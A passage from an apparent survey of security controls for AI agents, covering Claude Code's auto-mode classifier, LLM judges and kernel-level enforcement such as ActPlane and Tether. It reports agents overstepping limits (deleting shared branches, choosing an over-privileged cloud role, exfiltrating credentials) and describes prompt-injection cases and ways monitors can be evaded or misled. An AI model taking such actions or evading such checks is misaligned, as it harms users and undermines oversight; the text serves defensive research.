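Data flow is harder to track when an agent uses a shell. Suppose a coding agent runs a Python script that reads the budget and the supplier's page and writes a new file. The harness receives the command and the text it prints, but no record of which data the script used for each part of the file. Zheng and colleagues point out that checks on tool calls also miss what a compiled program does once it has started.

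The harness could label everything a shell command produces as private and untrusted. This would be safe for later tool calls, but it would make the labels spread even faster, and it would not stop the script from using the network directly. A sandbox can block the network, and the kernel could keep labels attached to data as it moves between processes and files. AgentDojo's tasks use tools for email, banking, travel and similar services, so the results above are weak evidence about coding agents, which do much of their work in a shell.

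### A permitted flow can still be unwanted

Labels record where data came from and who may receive it, but not whether it is correct or whether the user wants the action. In the example with Ana, an injection in the supplier's page could make the quarantined model produce a false comparison. The email would still pass every check, because Ana is allowed to read private text and the body is allowed to contain untrusted data. The developer could require a trusted body, but then the agent could not email anything based on a web page.

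Garby and colleagues think the attack on the bill payment shows a limit of information-flow control in general. The genuine file and the attacker's version have the same source and the same label, so a system could tell them apart only by judging their contents. CaMeL's developers had encountered a similar attack and excluded it from the threats they aimed to stop.

Labels are even less useful when there is no attacker. In the tidy-up example, the command comes from the user's own request, and the interview notes have the same secrecy and trust labels as the worthless files beside them. Most of the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues studied were also accidents. An agent can act on the wrong target even when it uses only trusted data.

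## Can a mediator judge whether an action fits the user's intent?

A sandbox, a policy rule and a data label can all treat deleting a worthless file and deleting somebody's only notes as the same action. The difference is what the user wanted. Intent-level mediation decides whether to allow an action by comparing it with what the user asked for. To do this, the harness can ask the user before each action, ask a second model, or have a model write a policy for the task before work starts.

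### Asking the user

Users know best what they meant, but they approve nearly all permission requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high rate does not prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented and only 3% of the individual requests, which suggests that they examine a plan more closely than a command.

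Anthropic also tested directly whether people pay attention to permission requests. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with real data, but the decline during a session is still what we would expect from approval fatigue.

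Many users avoid approval questions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Five percent of the users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

### Asking a second model

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model takes over most approvals. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that version 2.1.283 extended it to every plan.

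Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that determines whether to allow or block each shell command, web request and change outside the project. The harness lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without this check. The harness also suspends the user's broad rules allowing interpreters, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

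The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the tool results, where prompt injections usually appear. A separate detector scans those results and adds a warning for the agent if they look like an attack.

The classifier's instructions include more than twenty rules, with a few exceptions, about what to block, such as destroying data or sending it to outsiders. It must also decide whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised unless the user has said otherwise. A first pass gives a quick answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the classifier reviews the same information again, reasoning step by step. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can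 try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness asks the user how to proceed.

Anthropic published these error rates for the version that used Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test | Error | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees' work | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
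| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Harmful action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent, trying to help, goes further than the user would approve. Auto mode caught about 83% of the 52 overeager actions in the sample, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The false-alarm rate is low, but if 10 of every 10,000 actions were overeager, the classifier would block about 40 harmless actions along with about 8 overeager ones.

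In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Giving the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages instead, the classifier missed fewer harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

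Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, many more than the paid testers did. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

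### Vague requests

A mediator also needs a request that is clear enough to compare with the action. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. Anthropic says auto mode would block both actions.

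*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents with harmless but incomplete requests. The requests vary in whether the intended action is clear, whether they identify a single target, and whether the operation is narrow or could affect a lot. Agents overstepped the user's intended limits across the models and harnesses tested.

"Tidy up this project folder" is unclear in all three ways. One user might want the `.tmp` files deleted, while another might want them moved to an archive. If the agent proposes the same command for both users, a mediator that has only the request and the command has to give both the same answer. The mediator can ask what the user meant, but frequent questions bring back approval fatigue.

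### How closely judges match professionals

Clearer requests make actions easier to judge, but professionals still disagree about some of them. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on agents that look for security flaws in computer systems. Clients usually limit this work to certain machines and forbid certain techniques, so an action can be acceptable on one machine and a serious breach on another.

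The researchers designed 30 tasks in which the easiest route to the goal breaks the user's stated limits. They collected 100 agent sessions with 4,897 tool calls, and five professional security testers independently labelled every call. A majority of the testers labelled 7.7% of the calls as violations. All five agreed on 88.1% of the calls, and their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64.

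Eight models then judged the same calls with five different amounts of information. Caldwell and colleagues measured recall r, the share of violations that the judge caught, and precision p, the share of flagged calls that really were violations. They combined these into

F1 = 2pr / (p + r).

The professionals' average F1 was 0.78 when each was compared with the majority of the other four. The table shows some of the models' results. Every judge also saw the proposed call and a set of general rules.

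| Judge | Additional information | Recall | Precision | F1 | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Request and earlier calls | 87% | 50% | 0.64 | $3.22 |
| GLM-5.2 | Full session so far | 86% | 53% | 0.66 | $6.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Request | 94% | 39% | 0.55 | $4.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Request | 81% | 42% | 0.55 | $2.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Request and earlier calls | 43% | 58% | 0.49 | $4.37 |

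A session averaged 49 calls, so the cheaper GLM-5.2 configuration would cost a modest amount, about 16 cents per session. False alarms are a bigger problem than cost. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the most violations, but it flagged 19% of all calls, or about nine per session. If a person had to review each one, approval fatigue would soon return.

The setup in the last row of the table resembles the original auto mode, which used the same model and similar information. Sonnet 4.6 caught 43% of the violations here, but 83% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test. Anthropic gave its classifier more detailed instructions and tested it on different actions, so neither figure reliably predicts how a judge will perform on another kind of work.

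When judges could not see the user's request, the median judge caught only 0.5% of the violations. Caldwell and colleagues conclude that fixed policies cannot enforce such limits. But their general rules told the judge to compare each call with the user's instruction, which this version of the test withheld, so the judge was almost certain to fail. A fixed policy written for one client that listed the client's permitted machines might have done much better.

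### When the command does not show its effect

A judge can understand the request perfectly and still not know what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which follows instructions stored in the project. In one project those instructions delete only the build files, but in another they also delete the source code and its history.

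The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind and paired each with a safe version that has the same request, files and command but runs a harmless program. Their system, Caper, first runs the command in a container without network access and records what it does. A judge compares a short report of the effects with the user's request. Caper then keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

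With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When Wu and colleagues replaced its classifier with Caper, using GPT-5.6-luna as the judge in both cases, the rate fell to 6.9%. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the safe twins, and Caper blocked 2.0%. On SABER, a broader benchmark of development tasks, the improvement was smaller, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

Caution alone did not produce this result. In the study's own harness, the same judge without the report allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks while blocking 61.8% of their safe twins. Asking a model to predict the effects reduced harm to 3.9% but did not reduce the false alarms. When the judge saw a report of the observed effects, it allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the twins. Each dangerous task and its safe twin closely resemble the runs in the earlier argument that share a view, and the report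 helps because it lets the judge tell them apart.

However, the report describes only one run. A malicious program could detect the test container and wait until later to do harm, or plant misleading text in the report. Wu and colleagues did not test Caper against attackers who adapt to it in these ways.

### Judges that read the attacker's text

The extra information that helps a judge can also mislead it. An attacker's web page that persuades the agent an upload is necessary may also persuade a judge that reads it. Auto mode avoids this by hiding tool results from its classifier, but the classifier then cannot tell whether the agent found a job's number in a real list or made it up. The ScopeJudge judges that saw the full session could read both the tool results and the agent's reasoning, but Caldwell and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could manipulate those judges.

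Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections, and none of its 720 attempts against Claude models in auto mode succeeded. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode.

### Writing a policy before work starts

A model can also write a policy before the agent reads anything an attacker might control. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) introduced Conseca, a Google prototype that does this. Its policy model receives the user's request and information the developer trusts, such as file names and colleagues' addresses. It then writes a rule for each tool, with a readable reason. Ordinary software checks every action against those rules.

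Unlike the fixed rule languages described earlier, Conseca writes a new set of rules for each request. For example, if Alice asks the agent to answer urgent emails about work, Conseca's policy lets the agent send messages from her account to addresses at her company if the subject contains "urgent". The policy forbids the agent to delete any email.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks, running each five times. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that banned all changes. The researchers also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security flaws. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca allowed forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks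 in urgent emails.

That exception shows the method's main limit. If the user asks the agent to do whatever a manager's email says, the policy model has to set permissions without reading the email. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* adds that Conseca's guarantees assume a safe policy model, and that an agent under an attacker's influence could look for harmful actions the policy allows.

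#### Pincer's model of the user

Trusted information can be misleading too. *Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who adds a file called `taxreturn2025-corrected.txt` to a shared project. When the user later asks for a summary of their tax documents, both the agent and a judge may treat the file as part of the task.

Pincer makes decisions about files instead of commands. The agent starts with only the names and locations of files and has to request access to each one. A separate model, which the researchers call a digital twin, decides on the user's behalf. It learns the user's habits from earlier requests, the permissions the user granted and the files that the agent needed for each task. The twin votes three times, and the agent gets access only if every vote is in favour:

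- The first vote uses the user's requests and the history of file access. Pincer replaces each part of a file's path with a random code, so the twin can recognise a familiar folder but a misleading name has no effect.
- The second vote adds the file's contents and the agent's reason for wanting it, which makes it possible to apply rules such as "never open a file that contains secrets".
- The third vote uses the same information as the first, plus a policy that the twin wrote at the start of the session. This helps it notice when an injected instruction has widened the task.

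Rathee and colleagues prove that Pincer never grants access unless the first vote is in favour. This follows directly from requiring all three votes to be in favour, and the proof does not guarantee that the first vote is correct.

The researchers tested Pincer on two invented users, a software developer and a litigator, with 138 attacks and 161 ordinary requests. They adapted Conseca to control file access for this comparison. The table includes only cases in which the agent asked for the file in question.

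| System | Developer: harmful access granted | Developer: wanted access granted | Litigator: harmful access granted | Litigator: wanted access granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with general safety rules | 48.9% | 98.1% | 30.9% | 93.7% |
| Judge with unprotected memory | 61.9% | 98.1% | 32.6% | 96.2% |
| Adapted Conseca | 63.5% | 91.3% | 16.0% | 98.1% |
| Pincer | 28.4% | 89.7% | 8.1% | 90.9% |

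Pincer granted about half as many harmful requests as the adapted Conseca, but refused about a tenth of the requests the user wanted. The other defences used two to five times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and Pincer used two to three times as many as those defences. The tests used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the developer and Muse Spark 1.2 for the litigator, so the two users' results are not directly comparable. Language models generated the users' histories, and real people may be less predictable.

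#### How much each approach leaves open

Most tests measure only what an agent tried to do. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, instead asked several defences about calls that AgentDojo's tasks do not need. They gave each unnecessary call a weight, from 1 for reading something harmless to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people, and calculated

leakage = weight of unnecessary calls allowed / weight of all unnecessary calls.

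With Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions, auto mode's leakage was 0.30. Progent, which writes and updates a policy for each task, had a leakage of 0.10. Auto mode lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 3.4 percentage points, while Progent did not lower it. A policy for each task can therefore be much tighter without reducing the number of ordinary tasks completed. But AgentDojo's tasks involve services such as banking and email, where each tool has a narrow purpose. A tight policy is harder to write for a coding agent's shell.

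### When the harmful request comes from the user

All three forms of mediation rely on the request to express what the user wants. It did not in Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, where a researcher wrote a prompt that a colleague then gave to Claude Code. Claude sent out the colleague's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

Anthropic argues that the action matched the request, so only limits on files and network traffic could have stopped it. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing.

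Other evidence supports the first part of this argument. Conseca treats whatever the user types as trusted input, and Pincer is explicitly designed on the assumption that no attacker controls the user. When the user's message contained the instruction to make a call, auto mode allowed every call that Sharma and colleagues tried. A confirmation prompt would have gone to the person who had just been tricked. A clear description of the upload might have alerted the colleague, but the study of paid testers suggests that many people would have approved it anyway.

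A judge can refuse some actions whatever the user says, so the conclusion that only file and network limits can help is slightly too strong. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode should never approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. To do so, users must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The model interprets a fixed prohibition instead of comparing the action with the user's intent, and it can still fail to recognise a violation. The announcement does not report a repeat of the February exercise with the new rule.

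File and network limits cannot determine whether a permitted action fits the user's intent, as the upload through Cowork's approved domain showed. In another case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Claude could have assigned either role through the same service with the same credentials, so a rule about files or destinations could not have blocked one and allowed the other. Auto mode stopped the action because the role gave far more access than the user had requested.

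Such limits also help only if somebody has set them, and Claude Code's defaults leave credentials readable.

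## Can checks on meaning be tied to enforcement in the operating system?

A judge such as Claude Code's auto mode has access to the user's request but can't observe what a command does once it starts, while the kernel can observe the command's actions without access to the request. Running both checks separately still leaves gaps, as with the two clients' storage accounts. Several recent designs therefore pass information between the layers. Some only record the combined information, while others use it to block actions.

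### Matching the model's output to system events

A harness can log an agent's tool calls, and ordinary security monitors can log system calls, but neither log shows which model output led to which system call. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that collects both kinds of information and links them. The tool uses eBPF, a Linux feature that checks that small programs are safe and then runs them inside the kernel when chosen events occur.

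AgentSight attaches one group of eBPF programs to the functions in encryption libraries that send and receive encrypted traffic, which lets it capture the model's prompts and responses as plain text. Another group records process starts, opened files and network connections, and discards events from processes that do not descend from the agent. To link a system event to a model response, AgentSight checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event occurred within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response, and whether the event contains a file name, web address or command from the response. A second language model then reads the combined record and reports anything suspicious, with a confidence score.

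In one test, an agent that was building a program followed a hidden instruction on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its task. In two others, AgentSight helped identify an agent that kept repeating a failed web search and a team of six agents that blocked one another's access to files. AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9%, an average of 2.9%.

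Three case studies cannot show how often AgentSight would miss an attack or flag harmless work. The timing clue also helps little with a script that runs for several minutes after the model's response. AgentSight only observes, and its second model works in the background, so the file may be gone before anyone reads the warning. That model also reads the attacker's text, which might mislead it.

Ancestry does not help either when an unrelated program continues what the agent began. For example, an agent's script might write a settings file that a scheduled program, which the agent did not start, reads a minute later. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, track such cases by marking the agent's process in the kernel and spreading the mark by four rules:

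1. A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it.
2. A marked process marks any regular file it writes to.
3. A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
4. When a marked process ends, the process that started it becomes marked.

Write m(x) = 1 if a process or file x has the mark and m(x) = 0 otherwise. Each rule then performs the same update from a source to a target:

m(target) ← m(target) OR m(source).

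The mark is attached to the file, not its name, so it survives renaming. The fourth rule keeps short-lived helper processes in the record, but it can also mark a parent process that never used the helper's output.

Cui and colleagues tested this on a prepared workload. An agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an independent program then read it. Langfuse, a tool that records what an application reports about itself, was used for comparison, and its record of the chain stopped at the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, which covered two ways of storing the marks on two types of processor. The runs all repeated the same workload, so they are evidence of consistency but not of how well Agent-Warden would handle other cases. In a stress test, it slowed the computer by 0.2% to 3.5%.

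Agent-Warden has no information about prompts, and, like AgentSight, it blocks nothing. It does not yet follow data through network connections or through pipes, which pass one program's output directly to another. The marks also disappear when the computer restarts.

### Isolation can hide the agent from monitors

Both tools need access to the kernel that handles the agent's system calls, and a strong sandbox may block that access. Cowork's virtual machine, for example, confines Claude but also keeps out companies' security software. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that these are not the same as live monitoring. The lack of live monitoring is a problem for companies whose compliance rules require them to monitor every computer, and Anthropic advises other developers to discuss it with customers early.

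eBPF programs on the host would face the same barrier. A developer could run them inside the virtual machine instead, but there, as with Cowork's second proxy, an attacker could probably disable them more easily. gVisor creates a similar difficulty, because the host's kernel receives only the system calls that gVisor makes itself. A developer who chooses stronger isolation therefore has to build more of the monitoring into the sandbox.

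### Rules that the agent writes and the kernel enforces

ActPlane, which shares three developers with AgentSight, also blocks actions. It builds on the study of 64 projects' instruction files, which found that most policies omit facts needed to apply them. Zheng and colleagues argue that the agent should fill in these facts, since it already reads the project and can find out details such as which command runs the tests. The agent writes its rules in a small language, a compiler turns them into compact tables, and eBPF programs use the tables to apply the rules to every process the agent starts.

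Each rule names a source, such as the agent's program or a particular file, and an operation that the source may not affect freely. It also specifies one of three effects. `notify` lets the operation go ahead and sends the agent a message, `block` refuses the operation before it happens, and `kill` ends the process just after the operation. A rule can also include a reason, which the harness passes to the model, and an exception that depends on earlier events.

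The kernel applies rules about data by attaching labels to processes, files and network destinations. A process that reads `.env`, a file that often contains secret keys, gets that file's label. The label then passes to every file the process writes and every process it starts, and a rule can forbid any process with the label from connecting to an outside server. Unlike labels kept in the harness, such as those in FIDES, ActPlane's labels follow data through a script. But ActPlane labels whole processes and files, so a program that reads a secret and then writes unrelated data still passes the label on.

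An agent under an attacker's influence might write weak rules or try to relax existing ones. ActPlane limits the damage by arranging groups of processes, called domains, in a hierarchy. Write R(d) for the rules that apply in domain d. Then

R(d) = R(parent of d) ∪ (rules added in d).

An agent can add rules for itself and for any agents it starts, but it cannot remove an inherited rule. The kernel rejects any addition that would alter an inherited rule and any new label that would satisfy an inherited rule's exception. Rules that a user or company loads before the agent starts therefore stay in force whatever happens to the agent. The agent's own rules protect only against its mistakes, because an attacker who controls the agent while it writes them can stop it from writing any.

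#### No commit until the tests pass

Suppose a project's instructions tell the agent to run the tests before committing, which means recording a new version of the project. It is not enough that the tests passed at some point, because the agent may have changed the code since. For a project written in Python, the agent could write this rule:

```
rule tests-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
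    unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
    since write "**/*.py"
  because "The code has changed since the tests last passed. Run pytest."
```

`AGENT` is the label on the agent's processes, `pytest` is the program that runs the tests, and `exits 0` means that `pytest` reported success. A commit may proceed only if the last successful test run came after the last change to a Python file.

| Agent's action | Result |
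|---|---|
| Edits `prices.py` | The agent must run the tests before committing |
| Runs `pytest`, and one test fails | No change, because `pytest` did not report success |
| Runs `git commit` | ActPlane ends `git` and returns the reason |
| Corrects `prices.py` and runs `pytest`, and every test passes | The agent may commit |
| Edits `README.md` | The agent may still commit, because this is not a Python file |
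| Edits `prices.py` again | The agent must run the tests again |
| Runs a release script that calls `git commit` | ActPlane ends `git` and returns the reason |

A check on tool calls could handle most of these steps if it kept a record, but it would probably miss the last one because the tool call contains only the name of the release script. The kernel handles the start of `git` no matter which program requests it.

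ActPlane does not inspect the contents of files, so it cannot tell a thorough set of tests from a trivial one. The rule also depends on the program's name, as a ban on `rm` does, so it would not apply to another program that did the same job as `git`.

#### What the tests of ActPlane found

Zheng and colleagues first had GPT-5.5 translate the 607 policies from their study that ActPlane could enforce. Each translation cost about three cents and compiled on the first or second attempt. A rule that compiles can still have the wrong meaning, so two AI agents cross-checked all the rules and people reviewed 100 of them. About two-thirds of the resulting clauses only notify the agent and would not stop any action.

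To test enforcement, the researchers selected 38 of these policies from 15 projects and had GPT-5.5 write five agent sessions for each. Two sessions complied with the policy, though one of them resembled a violation. The other three broke it, one through a direct tool call, one through a script and one through a file that looked harmless from outside. The researchers replayed all 190 sessions and let the tested agent continue for up to five more steps. They counted an outcome as correct if the system left a compliant session alone, or if it intervened in a violation and made the agent aware of the problem.

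| System | Correct outcomes | Violations handled correctly (of 114) | Compliant sessions left alone (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that reviews each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 48 |
| Text patterns for tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 48 |
| FIDES | 48.9% | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane without reasons | 53.7% | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 58 |

A system that never intervened would score 40% on this measure, because 76 of the 190 sessions were compliant. The three checks on tool calls scored only slightly higher, while ActPlane scored much higher.

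ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, and the checks on tool calls detected 34% to 40%. The systems did about equally well on direct violations, but the checks on tool calls caught almost none of the violations in the harmless-looking files. Two-thirds of the violations were indirect, so the size of ActPlane's lead depends partly on how the researchers built the test. ActPlane would help less with an agent that seldom runs scripts.

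Without giving reasons, ActPlane still detected 75.4% of violations, but only 31.4% of those detections led the agent to comply, compared with 97.7% when it gave reasons. An agent that gets a bare refusal does not know which rule it broke or how to continue, so it may give up or try something equally wrong. Reasons mainly help an agent that has made a mistake. If an attacker controls the agent, the protection comes from the refusal itself.

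ActPlane also raised 18 false alarms in the 76 compliant sessions (24%). Seventeen came from rules that the translating model had written too broadly. The version without reasons raised only one, probably because most of the 18 were unnecessary messages rather than blocked actions. The researchers showed the translating model what had gone wrong in the 28 missed violations and let it revise its rules once. The revised rules caught 26 of them, but the model had revised the rules using these same sessions, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

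In the main test, the language model Qwen3.6-27B both powered the agent and judged the outcomes. The researchers reviewed the judgements it had flagged as uncertain, plus 50 random ones, and agreed with all of them. When they repeated the test with a DeepSeek model in both roles, ActPlane scored 77.4%. However, the judge was told to count a violation as handled even if the agent never finished its task, so the score does not measure useful work. A smaller test on 21 coding tasks scored how well the agent carried out the user's request, and ActPlane raised that score by 9.9 points over an agent with no enforcement.

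The researchers also tested ActPlane on 361 workplace tasks from a safety benchmark, in which the agent is told to do something harmful, such as tampering with financial records. GPT-5.5 wrote rules from each task's description before the agent started. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these actions (74%). The remaining cases involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, and changes inside a service such as a database, where the kernel's events do not show the effect. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks in which the agent had acted safely without it. Because GPT-5.5 saw the harmful instruction before writing the rules, these results are little evidence of how well ActPlane would stop an injection that reaches the agent later.

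With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% and a demanding build of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown was at most 8.4%. No rule was broken during these measurements, so they do not include the time an agent spends recovering from a refusal.

### A new allowlist for every tool call

ActPlane's rules usually last for a whole session, although agents can add to them. AgentKernel, the design by Zou and colleagues, combines checks on meaning with checks on system calls. It would instead set new limits in two phases for each tool call.

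In the first phase, AgentKernel decides what the tool should be able to do. Fixed rules handle the clear cases, and a language model compares unclear ones with the user's goal. These checks take account of the agent's identity, the sources of its inputs, the trust labels on its memories and the access that the tool's developer declared. They produce an allowlist of files and network destinations. Several parties can restrict the list, and the tool receives only what all of them permit:

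S = S(developer) ∩ S(operator) ∩ S(context).

An operator who makes an overly generous setting therefore cannot give the agent more access than its developer allowed.

In the second phase, a privileged program uses eBPF to install the allowlist in the kernel before the tool starts. The same list applies to every process the tool starts. For the tampered charting tool in the earlier example, the allowlist would contain no outside servers, so the kernel would refuse the connection that sends the user's files to a stranger.

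Zou and colleagues aim to guarantee that no process started by a tool call t can make a system call outside Allow(t), the set of system calls permitted for t. This doesn't ensure that the set is right. If an attacker's text leads the language model to treat an upload as necessary, the kernel will permit the upload. The guarantee also requires that the agent can reach models, tools and stored data only through AgentKernel, and the people deploying it have to ensure this.

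No test results support any of this yet. The researchers have not verified the property with a proof checker, and they say they have yet to measure speed and security under realistic conditions. They also acknowledge that two of AgentKernel's trusted components are language models whose resistance to attack nobody has measured in this role. The speed of the kernel phase may not be a serious obstacle. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of ActPlane, a new rule reached the kernel in about 26 microseconds, so the language model's check would probably take most of the time in AgentKernel.

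### Judging a command after a trial run

AgentKernel has to predict what a tool will need. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google system that avoids this prediction by running each command first and then deciding whether to keep the result. Caper, which records a command's effects in a container, works similarly, but it uses a language model to judge the effects, while Tether checks them against fixed rules.

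The command runs in a disposable layer over the real file system, so its changes do not yet affect the user's files. Tether records the system calls, and a proxy holds any outgoing web requests. Tether then translates the calls into 11 kinds of action, including reading, copying, deleting and uploading. A monitor checks each action against the policy and updates the labels on the data. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

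In one example, an agent is allowed to upload a public status report to GitHub but not the company's confidential inventory. The agent uploads `report.txt`, then copies the inventory over it and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but refuses the second, because it gave `report.txt` the inventory's label during the copy. A check on only the command and destination would treat both uploads the same way.

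The translation cannot be exact, because system calls do not show whether a file a program wrote contains anything from a file it read. Like ActPlane, Tether assumes it does, which causes some false alarms.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved seven properties of it. One is that data labelled secret never reaches the model in a run that starts without secret data. The proofs apply to the 11 kinds of action, but do not establish that Tether always translates system calls into the right ones. The researchers tested the translation separately with randomly generated sequences of file operations and corrected the errors they found.

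They then replayed recorded agent sessions from two benchmarks of system administration and software work. For comparison, they ran an open-source version of auto mode with Claude Sonnet 5, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

| Monitor | Harmful sessions blocked | Harmless sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
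| Auto mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Most of Tether's false alarms occurred when the agent edited a protected system file although the task didn't call for it. A user might well want to know about such edits. In 17 cases, a command that searched a whole folder had opened a secret file, so Tether treated the contents as known to the agent and blocked its later actions. Auto mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts.

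The researchers developed Tether's policy by repeatedly running it on benchmark sessions and adjusting it, so its perfect score may not hold on unfamiliar tasks. The 344 sessions also include only those in which Tether could trace every action. Among the other sessions that the researchers could replay, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required a judgement about content, such as whether a change to a permitted source file was malicious. Sistla and colleagues say that no formal monitor can prevent such attacks without blocking useful work. Many of the remaining sessions used databases or background processes. Tether can block these or refer them to the user, but it cannot yet follow data through them.

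There are practical obstacles too. The tracing program slowed the experiments considerably. Tether can inspect encrypted web traffic only for the simulated servers in its tests, but an agent in ordinary use encrypts nearly all its web traffic.

### Giving web requests a meaning

Agents that use a web browser pose the same problem. Their tools are clicks and keystrokes, and a click at a given point on the screen might open an email on one page and delete it on another, so a rule about clicks would be nearly meaningless. The agent can also reach the same page by many routes, so a list of forbidden clicks would never be complete.

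*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead checks the requests that the browser sends to a website. Whichever button the agent clicks, an order reaches the shop as a request to a particular address. A file called an agent sitemap links each kind of request to a named action, such as `ViewCart` or `PlaceOrder`. Policies use these names to allow an action, deny it, or allow it under a condition, such as a total of no more than 50 dollars. If the request does not include the total, ceLLMate reads it from the checkout page. It can also count requests, so that an agent with a 50-dollar limit cannot place two orders of 49 dollars.

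When the user describes a task, ceLLMate uses a language model to select the relevant websites and the smallest sufficient set of policies from those written by the websites' developers or other trusted parties. The model receives only the request and the policy descriptions, so a malicious web page cannot influence the choice. The user confirms the selection, and the permissions stay fixed until the user changes them. If the request is too vague to identify a website, ceLLMate grants no access.

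Meng and colleagues tested policy selection on 209 shopping, travel and programming tasks. Three leading models each chose exactly the right policies at least 94% of the time in every category. One mistake was confusing a wish list with a shopping cart. Filling in values such as a price limit was harder. On 32 shopping tasks that required such values, the models got both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of cases.

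The researchers tested enforcement on GitLab, a site for managing code, with two tasks in which the user asks the agent to comment on an issue or vote for it. Their scripts attempted 12 attacks directly, such as deleting a project or creating an access token, to simulate an attacker with complete control of the agent. ceLLMate blocked all 12. Every attack needed an action that the policy did not permit, so the test shows that ceLLMate enforces its policies but not that the policies would be adequate for other tasks. A series of page visits took 7.25% longer with a map of 100 requests and 15% longer with a map of 300.

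Where a map is incomplete or wrong, the user is no safer than without ceLLMate. The researchers built the map for GitLab by hand, and it covers 51 of the site's functions. They expect website developers to write and publish such maps, as they already write documentation for programmers, and to update them whenever the site changes. The maps also do not cover WebSockets, which are continuous connections that many sites use for live updates and whose messages often have a format specific to the site.

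Naming the action does not show whether its content is acceptable. If the user asks the agent to comment on an issue, ceLLMate permits comments, so an injected instruction could make the agent post a comment containing a phishing link or private information.

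## Can limited authority and reversible actions make the gap matter less?

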